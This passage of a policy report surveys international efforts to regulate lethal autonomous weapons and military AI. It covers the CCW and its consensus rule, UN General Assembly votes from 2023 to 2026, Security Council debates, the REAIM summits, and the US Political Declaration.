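The General Assembly could also start treaty talks by a majority vote, or a group of willing states could organise their own. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Robert in den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if the CCW could not agree. Governments have done this twice before, for anti-personnel landmines and for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. The best precedent within the CCW is its protocol on blinding lasers.

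| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of adoption | 1995 | 1997 | 2008 |
| Forum | CCW | Separate process started by Canada | Separate process started by Norway |
| Main prohibitions | Use and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer |
| United States, Russia and China | All three joined | None joined | None joined |

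The laser protocol shows that the CCW can ban a weapon before it becomes common on the battlefield, but blinding lasers were an easy case. The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but lets armed forces use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors. No major armed force had come to depend on blinding lasers, most people found them repugnant, and the United States had renounced them shortly before the conference.

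Autonomous weapons are much harder to give up. Armed forces already value them, particularly where an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The category is also broad and defined by what a machine does, and the same drone may have both autonomous and supervised modes. The closest equivalent to the laser protocol would be a ban on one narrow category of autonomous weapons, such as those that target people. In September, the GGE did not adopt the ICRC's proposal for such a ban, so even this would be difficult to agree on in the CCW.

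Landmines were more like autonomous weapons in this respect, because armed forces used them widely and many officers considered them essential. In 1996 CCW members agreed only to tighten an existing protocol, which still permitted the mines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to return and sign one by the end of 1997. Those governments finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. Governments that opposed the ban could refuse to sign it but could not stop the others from adopting it.

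Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to open negotiations on a ban. Its process began in February 2007, and states agreed on a treaty in Dublin 15 months later, in May 2008. Docherty gave the same period in rejecting the American timetable.

CCW members later tried to write their own protocol on cluster munitions. In 2011, the United States and other countries with large stocks supported a text that would have banned only older models. About 50 states refused because it would have undercut the stricter treaty they had already made. The consensus rule thus helps any government that prefers no agreement to the one on offer, whether it is a military power or, as in 2011, a supporter of stricter law.

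The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, blames the consensus rule for the CCW's failure to adopt any new weapons law in 30 years. A partial exception is the binding protocol on explosive remnants of war that members adopted in 2003, but it mainly obliges governments to clear unexploded munitions after the fighting and does not ban any weapon.

### A treaty without the main military powers

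Singapore's doubt about a treaty without the most capable states applies most directly to a treaty made outside the CCW. South Korea similarly warned in September that competing sets of norms would weaken one another. The landmine and cluster munition treaties offer some evidence for and against these concerns.

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaties have also had some effect on countries outside them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The United States had not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, but many potential buyers and investors came from countries that had.

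The same treaties have been much weaker in a major war. Russia has used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. This did not violate the treaties because the United States is not a member of either.

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could still ban its members from building, buying or exporting certain systems. That might slow the spread of these systems to smaller armed forces and armed groups, particularly if countries that make important components joined. The treaty would also give members a common legal definition to use in export controls and contracts. The seven states that proposed negotiations could restore the prohibitions missing from the September text, because they would not have to accept every deletion that Russia or the United States demanded.

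Public disapproval would probably have less effect on autonomous weapons than it did on mines. Investigators can photograph a mine or an unexploded bomblet and often identify its manufacturer. Autonomy depends partly on software, and Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. A government accused of using an autonomous weapon could say that an operator had approved the strike, and outsiders might have no way to check.

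Such a treaty would do least to limit competition among the United States, China and Russia, which could continue to build autonomous weapons. It might eventually influence them if their allies refused to buy or host these weapons. But many US allies would hesitate to join a treaty that prevented them from fighting alongside American forces. The cluster munitions treaty allows members to take part in joint operations with non-members, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar provision.

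Tegmark wants frustrated governments to leave the CCW process now. Rauf expects them to wait to see whether the new mandate produces meaningful results by 2028. Waiting keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, though neither has promised to accept binding rules. Negotiating outside the CCW now would probably produce a stronger treaty, but fewer military powers would support it and some members might later leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear an attack by Russia, which never joined it. They would face similar pressure if they gave up autonomous weapons while Russia kept building them.

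## UN General Assembly votes and Security Council debates on military AI

When an objection blocks progress on autonomous weapons in the CCW, governments can take the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with more than 150 states in favour each time, and in 2024 it also began voting on military AI more broadly. The resolutions are not binding. The United States supported the first two on autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it joined Russia in opposing the resolutions on both subjects. The Security Council could make binding rules, but it has only held debates on military AI.

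### What a majority can and cannot do

The Assembly deals with disarmament in its First Committee, where every member state has a seat. The committee votes on draft resolutions in the autumn. The full Assembly then votes on the same drafts, usually in December, and a draft becomes an Assembly resolution only if it passes this second vote.

No single state can stop a majority in the General Assembly from opening treaty negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that worked by consensus. The Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote a few days later. South Africa put the treaty's membership at 117 states in November 2025, according to a UN transcript of a First Committee meeting. The Assembly also voted in 2016 to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. States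 adopted that treaty in 2017, and 74 had joined it by October 2025, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

An Assembly majority could probably produce a treaty on autonomous weapons faster than the CCW can, but it could not make the main military powers join. The United States and Russia have stayed out of the Arms Trade Treaty, and Iran still cites the lack of consensus in 2013 as a reason for rejecting it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty.

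### Four votes on autonomous weapons

Austria led the sponsors of the first three resolutions on autonomous weapons. The counts below keep the committee and plenary votes apart.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | Two days of consultations in New York |
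| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Completion of the CCW elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | Normally follows in December | Negotiations on an instrument |

The totals depend partly on which states turn up to vote. In 2024 the yes vote rose from 161 in committee (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) to 166 in plenary. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the whole increase to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. In 2025 the yes vote rose from 156 in committee (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025) to 164 less than four weeks later. The rise from 156 to 163 between the committee votes of 2025 and 2026 is within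 the range of these swings, so it doesn't show that opinion moved. It is more significant that support didn't fall when the sponsors asked for more.

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views, and 73 states sent theirs. In 2024 it went further and called for a meeting. Its 2025 text called for no new UN activity and left the next step to the CCW. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments were waiting for the results of the Geneva talks before deciding what to do next.

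Those results arrived in September 2026, and a month later the committee supported a text calling for negotiations on rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The Red Cross describes the text as a call "to negotiate an instrument" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Within three years the sponsors had gone from asking for opinions to asking for negotiations, but they had not used the Assembly's own power to convene them. The CCW conference in November did not do what the 163 states had asked.

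### How the main military powers voted

| Country | 2023, committee | 2024, plenary | 2025, plenary | 2026, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | For | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Not against | Abstained | Not against |
| India | Against | Not against | Neither against nor abstaining | Not against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |

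"Not against" means that a country voted in favour, abstained or was absent. The UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, which reports the 2024 plenary vote, names only the three countries that voted no: Belarus, North Korea and Russia.

The United States changed its position the most. According to the United Nations, its delegate supported the resolution in 2023 because reports by the Secretary-General could be useful, but warned against creating a parallel process that would weaken the CCW group. In November 2025 the American delegation objected that the new text contained language CCW members had not agreed to, including the phrase about future negotiations. It also objected to the Assembly returning to the subject in 2026 before anyone knew the outcome of the Review Conference.

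Some of this is consistent with the earlier American position, because the sponsors were now pushing the CCW towards negotiations. But the delegation also criticised the text for endorsing the New York consultations, "which were not helpful", although the United States had voted for the 2024 resolution that convened them. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration in Washington, greater international tension and objections to the wording probably all contributed to the new American vote. They give the same explanation for Israel, which moved from abstaining to voting no in the same year.

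Russia has opposed every text. In 2025 its delegate argued that the sponsors were trying to rewrite the CCW group's mandate by treating negotiations as its purpose. The objection has some basis, since the mandate did not promise negotiations, but the sponsors did not specify a treaty, and governments can also negotiate a political declaration.

Russia also rejected ethical requirements as subjective, opposed letting campaigners and companies take part on an equal footing with states, and did not want autonomous weapons on the Assembly's next agenda. The UN's *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025) shows Russia repeating these points two days later, just before the committee voted.

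India voted against the whole text in 2023 and has not done so since. That year the committee also voted on the text paragraph by paragraph. One paragraph expressed concern about several dangers of autonomous weapons, including "the risk of an emerging arms race"; 149 states voted to keep it and only India voted against. India also cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to these weapons.

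China abstained in 2023 and 2025. This is consistent with its position in Geneva in September 2026, when it supported further development of rules but wanted every CCW member to accept the next step. Russia and the United States voted against the October 2026 text, but China did not.

Supporters of the resolutions also disagree with one another, despite the large majorities. Before the 2025 vote, Britain spoke for a group of 15 countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. They welcomed the resolution's support for the CCW group but insisted that any negotiations take place inside the CCW and leave the type of outcome open. Two of the 15, Poland and Turkey, then abstained in the plenary. A vote for an Assembly resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government would join a treaty written by majority vote. Iran abstained for a different reason, objecting that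 the sponsors had not defined the weapons and seemed to be widening the subject from lethal autonomous weapons to all autonomous weapons.

### The New York consultations of May 2025

The consultations that the United States later criticised took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. They were the first meeting on autonomous weapons that the UN had held under a formal mandate in New York rather than Geneva. The location made it easier for some states to take part, because every UN member has a mission in New York but some have none in Geneva. Ninety-six states, about half of the UN's members, attended, along with campaigners, academics and international organisations. The chair of the CCW group briefed them, and experts led sessions on law, security, technology and ethics.

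Delegates also discussed police use of autonomous weapons, which human rights law covers, and the danger that armed groups might acquire such weapons. The CCW talks, which focus on humanitarian law, mostly leave these matters out. Some governments liked the Assembly because it includes all UN members and does not need consensus. Most still preferred the CCW for now and thought talks in New York should complement those in Geneva.

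Russia dismissed the meeting as a repetition of well-known positions by a limited number of states. The criticism is partly fair, because the consultations led to no concrete step. But they were meant to let governments discuss the Secretary-General's 2024 report and to support the CCW group, and many participants valued the chance to discuss human rights and proliferation.

### The wider resolutions on military AI

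In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, the countries behind the REAIM summits, proposed a separate General Assembly resolution on military AI other than autonomous weapons. For example, a system that analyses satellite images and recommends targets to a commander is not an autonomous weapon if people decide on each attack, but it can still make attacks faster or introduce errors that the commander does not notice. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239 that December and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect views.

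Guterres published the results in June 2025 in the report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. He had received 49 submissions, 31 from UN members and the rest from the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and companies. Bruun and colleagues compare those 31 members with the 73 states that had replied about autonomous weapons a year earlier, and suggest that governments are better prepared to discuss such weapons than other military uses of AI.

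Many of the states that replied wanted rules to focus on how armed forces use AI rather than on the technology itself. They also wanted the rules to cover a system's whole life, from design and purchase to use. This would allow regulation of software that has both civilian and military uses without restricting all of it. Their technical proposals included limits on where a system may operate and measures to let people understand and trace its decisions. They listed 11 subjects for further talks, including shared definitions, data, systems that directly support combat, and ways for governments to build confidence in one another.

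Guterres recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI within the UN. Some governments had told him that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the work. He also encouraged regional groups to develop their own transparency measures.

The Netherlands and South Korea made a more modest proposal in their 2025 resolution, calling for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors preferred to go step by step, without a fixed end point, because some governments were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their policies. The committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 with five votes against and five abstentions. The UN's *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated transcript, gives 163 votes in favour, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S.,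 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166.

The plenary adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. India had voted in favour in committee. China neither opposed the text nor abstained on it, though it abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons the same day. The Assembly also passed a resolution that day on AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

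### Why the United States and Russia opposed informal talks

The American delegate said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The United States feared that the resolution would be a first step towards a global regime with centralised control over the technology and American soldiers. It argued that this would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate also pointed out that the US military had been the first to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons, and offered to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN.

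The resolution provided for three days of discussions, which the UN secretariat expected to cost about $77,600, and gave the UN no control over anyone's AI. The American objection makes more sense as a prediction about later steps, since Guterres had recommended a dedicated process on military AI. But no later resolution could have placed American forces under UN control without American consent.

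Russia objected to the sponsors' vocabulary as well as their plan. It called "responsible use" of military AI an exclusively Western idea and said that criteria such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" do not exist in humanitarian law. It also complained that the text promoted the REAIM summits, which it considers unrepresentative. Russia suggested that governments could discuss military AI at no extra cost in the UN Disarmament Commission, which all UN members can attend. But the United States told the same committee that the Commission was "stuck in a state of paralysis" because it had agreed on almost nothing in 26 years.

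Other countries also distrusted the word "responsible". Iran feared that governments would use the term to restrict access to technology, and wanted a full study before anyone claimed that existing law applies completely to AI. Mexico voted for the resolution but complained that the sponsors had decided what "responsible" meant before other members could discuss it. Unlike Russia, Mexico wanted stronger language, including clear references to human control. Egypt, another supporter, also wanted more on human control and thought the text gave too much weight to the benefits of military AI.

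The United States, Russia and India all rejected the resolution's references to human rights law, and India and Russia argued that humanitarian law governs armed conflict. Their view matters most in long occupations and in operations that fall between war and policing, where human rights law sets stricter limits on killing. The sponsors kept the references, but these three countries can insist on removing them from any text that needs consensus.

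The sponsors scheduled the exchanges for June 2026 in Geneva and opened them to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies. According to Bruun and colleagues, the choice of Geneva suggests governments wanted to draw on the expertise built up there during the autonomous weapons talks. The UN's disarmament office was to write a factual summary for the First Committee's 2026 session. The summary would not commit participants to anything, so states would have to decide separately to create a dedicated process. Russia had wanted to know in advance what status the summary would have and who would approve it.

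### Why the Security Council has only debated AI

The Security Council has held three formal meetings on AI and international security, and its members held an informal one in April 2025. Britain convened the first formal meeting in 2023, the United States the second in 2024 and South Korea the third on 24 September 2025. South Korea organised its meeting as an open debate, in which countries outside the 15-member Council can speak, and reported that about 80 states and observers took part. Participants discussed misuse of AI, the loss of human control and ways to use the technology for peace.

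South Korea wanted members to consider how to gain the benefits of AI while limiting the risks, and what role the Council should play, but it was not seeking a decision. Under Council procedure, a debate is much easier to arrange than a resolution. Members take turns presiding for a month, and the presiding country can usually schedule a debate on a subject of its choice. A resolution fails if any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) vetoes it.

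A Security Council resolution to limit military AI would have had little chance of passing. The United States and Russia could each veto a binding resolution, and neither had any obvious reason to accept one. Six weeks after the September debate, both voted in the First Committee against holding three days of informal talks. The United States had been willing to convene a debate in 2024, under the previous administration, but doing so did not require it to accept any limits.

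The Council might find it easier to act on proliferation, where the permanent members share more interests. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every state to take measures to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from armed groups. The Council could impose a similar duty for autonomous weapons without asking the permanent members to give up any of their own. Such a resolution would address one of the dangers governments raised with Guterres, but it would not slow the competition between the permanent members.

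## The military AI summits and the US-led Political Declaration

The UN General Assembly first voted on military AI beyond autonomous weapons in late 2024. By then the Netherlands and South Korea had each hosted a summit on the subject outside the UN, and 58 states had endorsed a declaration written by the United States. The declaration and the summit texts are all voluntary. The third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, produced the most practical text, but only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed it at the time, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

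### Why governments went outside the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits to discuss military AI beyond the autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda, according to *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Some military AI is used far from the battlefield, such as software that helps decide which officers to promote.

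The summits also give no country a veto, so a country that objects to a text can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from doing so. The hosts still have reason to compromise, because a text with few endorsements has little influence. Before the Seoul summit, organisers held workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online meeting for Europe and North America.

Companies and researchers take part alongside governments, which matters because civilian firms develop most of the technology. Korean companies also demonstrated and promoted their products in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel during the Seoul summit, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

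### The Hague, February 2023

About 2,000 people attended the first summit, on 15 and 16 February 2023. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, said they came from more than 80 countries and that more than 60 countries had endorsed the outcome. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published a month later by Just Security, an American forum on security law, counts 57 endorsing countries. The United States and China both endorsed the outcome, and Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not.

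The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points, most of which recognise a problem or invite someone to study it. Endorsers promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI. They also invite states to write national strategies for responsible military AI and share what they learn.

One point in the Call to Action describes the dilemma behind an arms race. Endorsers accept that armed forces that adopt AI slowly may fall behind their rivals, while those that adopt it before enough testing may cause accidental harm. The only remedy they propose is to exchange more lessons about reducing risk. The Call to Action gives a government that fears falling behind no assurance that its rivals are also taking time to test.

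The text does not mention autonomous or nuclear weapons. Reuters reported in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* that human rights experts and academics complained that it was not binding and did not address dangers such as AI-guided drones. China endorsed the text but recommended working through the UN.

### Seoul, September 2024

Ninety-six countries sent government representatives to the second summit, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain were co-hosts. By the end, 61 states supported the outcome, though *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) later put the total at 63. The United States endorsed the outcome, while China, India and Israel attended but declined to. The organisers had not invited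 Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) is the only one of the three summit texts that lists "an arms race" among the risks of military AI. It also identifies the uses that deserve most attention, including weapons, software that advises commanders in combat, and cyber operations. But it contains no call to slow down, and one of its 20 points is an assurance that work on responsible AI need not hamper research, development or experimentation.

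The Blueprint's principles are more specific than those of 2023. Under them, armed forces should keep people appropriately involved, including through "human judgement and control over the use of force", and personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. In Geneva two years later, the CCW experts dropped traceability and explainability from their report because some delegations objected. The summit could keep such terms partly because objectors could not remove them and partly because its text had no legal force. The United States, for example, endorsed the Blueprint in the same year it disputed in the CCW whether humanitarian law requires traceability.

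China, the Blueprint's most important potential supporter, refused to endorse it mainly because of a sentence on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In that sentence, endorsers called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons.

An RSIS commentary argued that the Blueprint's main weakness was its lack of implementation guidance and funding. Few armed forces have enough lawyers and engineers to review AI systems properly. The commentary proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the text.

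### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain held the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, five months later than planned. The organisers wanted to turn the earlier principles into instructions that a defence ministry could follow. The Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) recommends that armed forces assess risks before they deploy a system and update the assessment as conditions change. It also recommends that they train operators and commanders, keep audit trails and report incidents, and that each government name an official to coordinate the work, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

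Testing is one example of the added detail. Suppose an army buys software that picks out artillery targets from drone video, and tests it over open farmland. The Pathways recommend linking each system to the uses the army has tested it for, so the army would need to test the software again before relying on it in a city. If the software later recommended a bus as a target, the audit trail could help investigators find out why, and who accepted the recommendation.

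The text also suggests that governments reassure one another by sharing their policies and methods of legal review, holding joint exercises, visiting one another's facilities and considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These measures come closest to addressing an arms race, since they might stop one government from mistaking another's malfunction for an attack. All are voluntary, and governments need to share information only "where consistent with national security".

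Despite the extra detail, a government could endorse the Pathways and change very little, because many of the recommendations begin with "consider", "encourage" or "promote". The Pathways also omitted the Blueprint's references to an arms race and to human control of nuclear weapons, but added a warning that advances in AI, up to artificial superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe.

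More states endorsed the Pathways after the summit, bringing the total to 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). A later list, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, most of them European. Nine of the G20's 19 member countries are on it, as are three states with nuclear weapons: Britain, France and Pakistan.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
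|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Countries represented | More than 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Endorsements | 57 to more than 60, depending on the count | 61 at the close, later 63 | 35 at the close, later at least 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Did not endorse | Not invited | Absent |

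### Why fewer states endorsed the third text

Attendance fell only slightly between Seoul and A Coruña, so most of the drop in signatories came from governments that attended but declined to sign. Several delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Horowitz and Kahn explain in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that such tension would matter because governments unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign statements that Washington might oppose. In the weeks before the summit, Europeans had worried that the United States might annex Greenland.

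The extra detail may also have put some governments off. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. This is a problem for the whole REAIM approach, because the first two texts attracted wide support partly because endorsing them committed governments to so little.

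Spain's list gives some support to both explanations. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are not on it. All four had co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean UN resolution on military AI two months earlier, so they clearly did not object to discussing the subject. They rely heavily on American protection against Russia and may have been reluctant to sign without the United States. But the Pathways also called for more from their armed forces than the resolution had, and the list alone cannot show which consideration mattered more.

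RSIS thinks the process lost momentum because of the five-month delay. It rejects the idea that the UN's own talks drew support away, since the same two countries, the Netherlands and South Korea, sponsored them. This argument is not conclusive, because even if both countries wanted the two tracks to support each other, a foreign ministry with only a few arms control specialists could still decide to save its effort for the UN meeting in June.

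The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each might be safer if all of them accepted limits, but none wants to be the only one that does. Brekelmans said the speed of Russian and Chinese development made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly. The Pathways do not resolve this dilemma, because an endorser cannot check what other endorsers are doing and has no promise from Russia or China.

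### The American and Chinese refusals

The United States helped lead the first two summits but sent a much smaller delegation to the third, by which time its policy had changed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and accepts "any lawful use" of AI, according to Just Security. That standard is hard to reconcile with a text meant to recommend precautions beyond what the law requires. In late 2025, the administration had also voted against informal UN talks on military AI, saying they might lead to global control of the technology.

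In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said American officials were still talking with allies about coordinating responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration mainly objects to frameworks developed with international governing bodies. REAIM is not such a body and has no authority over anyone, so this objection only partly explains the American refusal.

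China's statement at A Coruña was close to the text it declined to endorse. Li Chijiang, who led the delegation, said weapons should always remain under human control and urged countries to comply with humanitarian law. Li also said China would "refrain from engaging in an AI arms race", according to a foreign ministry summary in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But China also intends to keep expanding its military use of AI, and Li did not say what China would refrain from building or buying. The statement also expressed support for the UN, as China had in 2023, and this preference may help explain the refusal.

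The most detailed explanation is an unofficial interpretation by Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily. Jin argues that China found the principle of "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would entrench a Western lead when China was catching up and wanted freedom to develop its own systems. Jin thinks the United States wanted to protect its existing lead and preferred to write rules with its allies. If Jin is right about both countries, each expected restraint to favour the other.

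### The US Political Declaration

The United States introduced its own text at the Hague summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Few governments endorsed the first version. American officials then removed a provision meant to keep people, rather than AI, in charge of nuclear weapons. The provision had made agreement harder because some states that wanted no nuclear weapons at all read it as accepting that such weapons were legitimate. A similar provision also made agreement harder in Seoul a year later, though the objection there did not come from states that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

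The revised declaration drew more support. By 13 November 2023, 45 states had joined the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reported that they included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China did not join. The total was 58 by the end of 2024.

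The declaration has ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce and explain them. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the text. Under these measures, states should:

- have their armed forces adopt the declaration's principles;
- take steps such as legal reviews to make sure they use AI lawfully;
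- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons;
- reduce unintended bias;
- make sure personnel take appropriate care;
- develop systems in ways that their own defence staff can audit;
- train users and commanders to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily;
- give each system a well-defined use;
- test it rigorously throughout its life;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

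Endorsing states also say they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. This wording is firmer than most of the Pathways, but it is a political promise that creates no new legal obligations. Outsiders cannot easily check whether states keep it. Steene and Jenks explain that the measure on auditing concerns a state's own defence personnel and gives no one else a right to inspect.

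Several of the declaration's measures come from existing American policy. The Pentagon already required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the wording on bias follows the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. So the United States was asking other governments to adopt practices it had already accepted. This limited what the declaration could change in the country with the largest military AI programme, but it also meant American officials had experience to share.

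More than 150 representatives from 60 countries met for two days in March 2024. The agenda drew heavily on Pentagon methods, including principles adopted during Donald Trump's first term, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The participants formed three working groups, one on testing and technical safeguards, another on training and documentation for military personnel, and a third on legal reviews and supervision by senior officials. They planned to meet again as a full group in 2025.

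Just Security reports that the process stopped when the administration changed that year. The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, and American forces may still follow similar rules under Pentagon directives. The other endorsers can continue to apply the ten measures, but they have lost the government that convened them and supplied much of the expertise. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of the declaration's training and support for less experienced armed forces.

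### The Global Commission and the Paris declaration

After the Hague summit, the Dutch foreign ministry set up an independent group of experts, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). Its report, *Responsible by Design*, came out in September 2025, and South Korea launched it at that month's Security Council debate. The title refers to the idea that armed forces should address legal and safety problems from the start of planning a system, when they are easier to correct than after delivery.

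The commission based its advice on three principles: international law applies, armed forces should develop and test AI systematically throughout its life, and the people who build and use it should be able to make informed decisions of their own. It then made five core recommendations, which RSIS compares with the Pathways:

| Commission's recommendation | In the Pathways? |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on international law and ethical principles | Yes |
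| Adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life | Yes |
| Agree a binding rule on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Create a permanent forum for dialogue | No |
| Create a central network of experts to share knowledge and help build skills | No |

The two recommendations that governments kept are ones they can carry out mostly on their own. The three they left out would require them to accept a new legal obligation or pay for a new institution. RSIS finds the omissions unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and few governments want to pay for another international body. But a permanent forum or expert network would have given REAIM some of the practical support that the Blueprint lacked.

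France used the AI Action Summit in Paris, another meeting outside the UN, to address weapons more directly. On 11 February 2025, some governments there adopted the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems, which is separate from the summit's main statement on civilian AI. The declaration covers a narrower subject than REAIM and overlaps with the CCW talks, where governments were then arguing about what "human control" requires. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI mentions the declaration among the initiatives under way, according to Bruun and colleagues.

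### Shared practice or scattered effort

Supporters of these texts argue that willing governments can develop good habits without waiting for a treaty. An army that tests its software properly is less likely to cause an accident, whether or not its rivals do the same. Horowitz and Kahn see REAIM as a bridge between diplomats, who tend to discuss restrictions, and armed forces, which already use AI and want to know how to do so safely. They think middle powers should continue the summits even if the United States and China take little or no part.

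This is a reasonable argument about accidents, but there is little evidence yet that the texts have changed what armed forces do. Neither Horowitz and Kahn nor the RSIS commentaries cite a government that cancelled, delayed or redesigned a system because of these texts. The United States does have rules on testing and review, but they predate the Political Declaration. The summits' clearest result is diplomatic. Their founders took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2024, which led to the first UN meeting on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) dates that meeting to 15–17 June 2026.

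The governments that complained to the Secretary-General about fragmentation also feared that initiatives outside the UN could undermine more inclusive efforts. The Blueprint lists REAIM, the Political Declaration, the CCW experts, two UN disarmament forums and regional conferences, and calls for them to complement one another. A small foreign ministry cannot send specialists to all of them. Governments can also choose the forum with the weakest requirements, and key terms may acquire different meanings in each.

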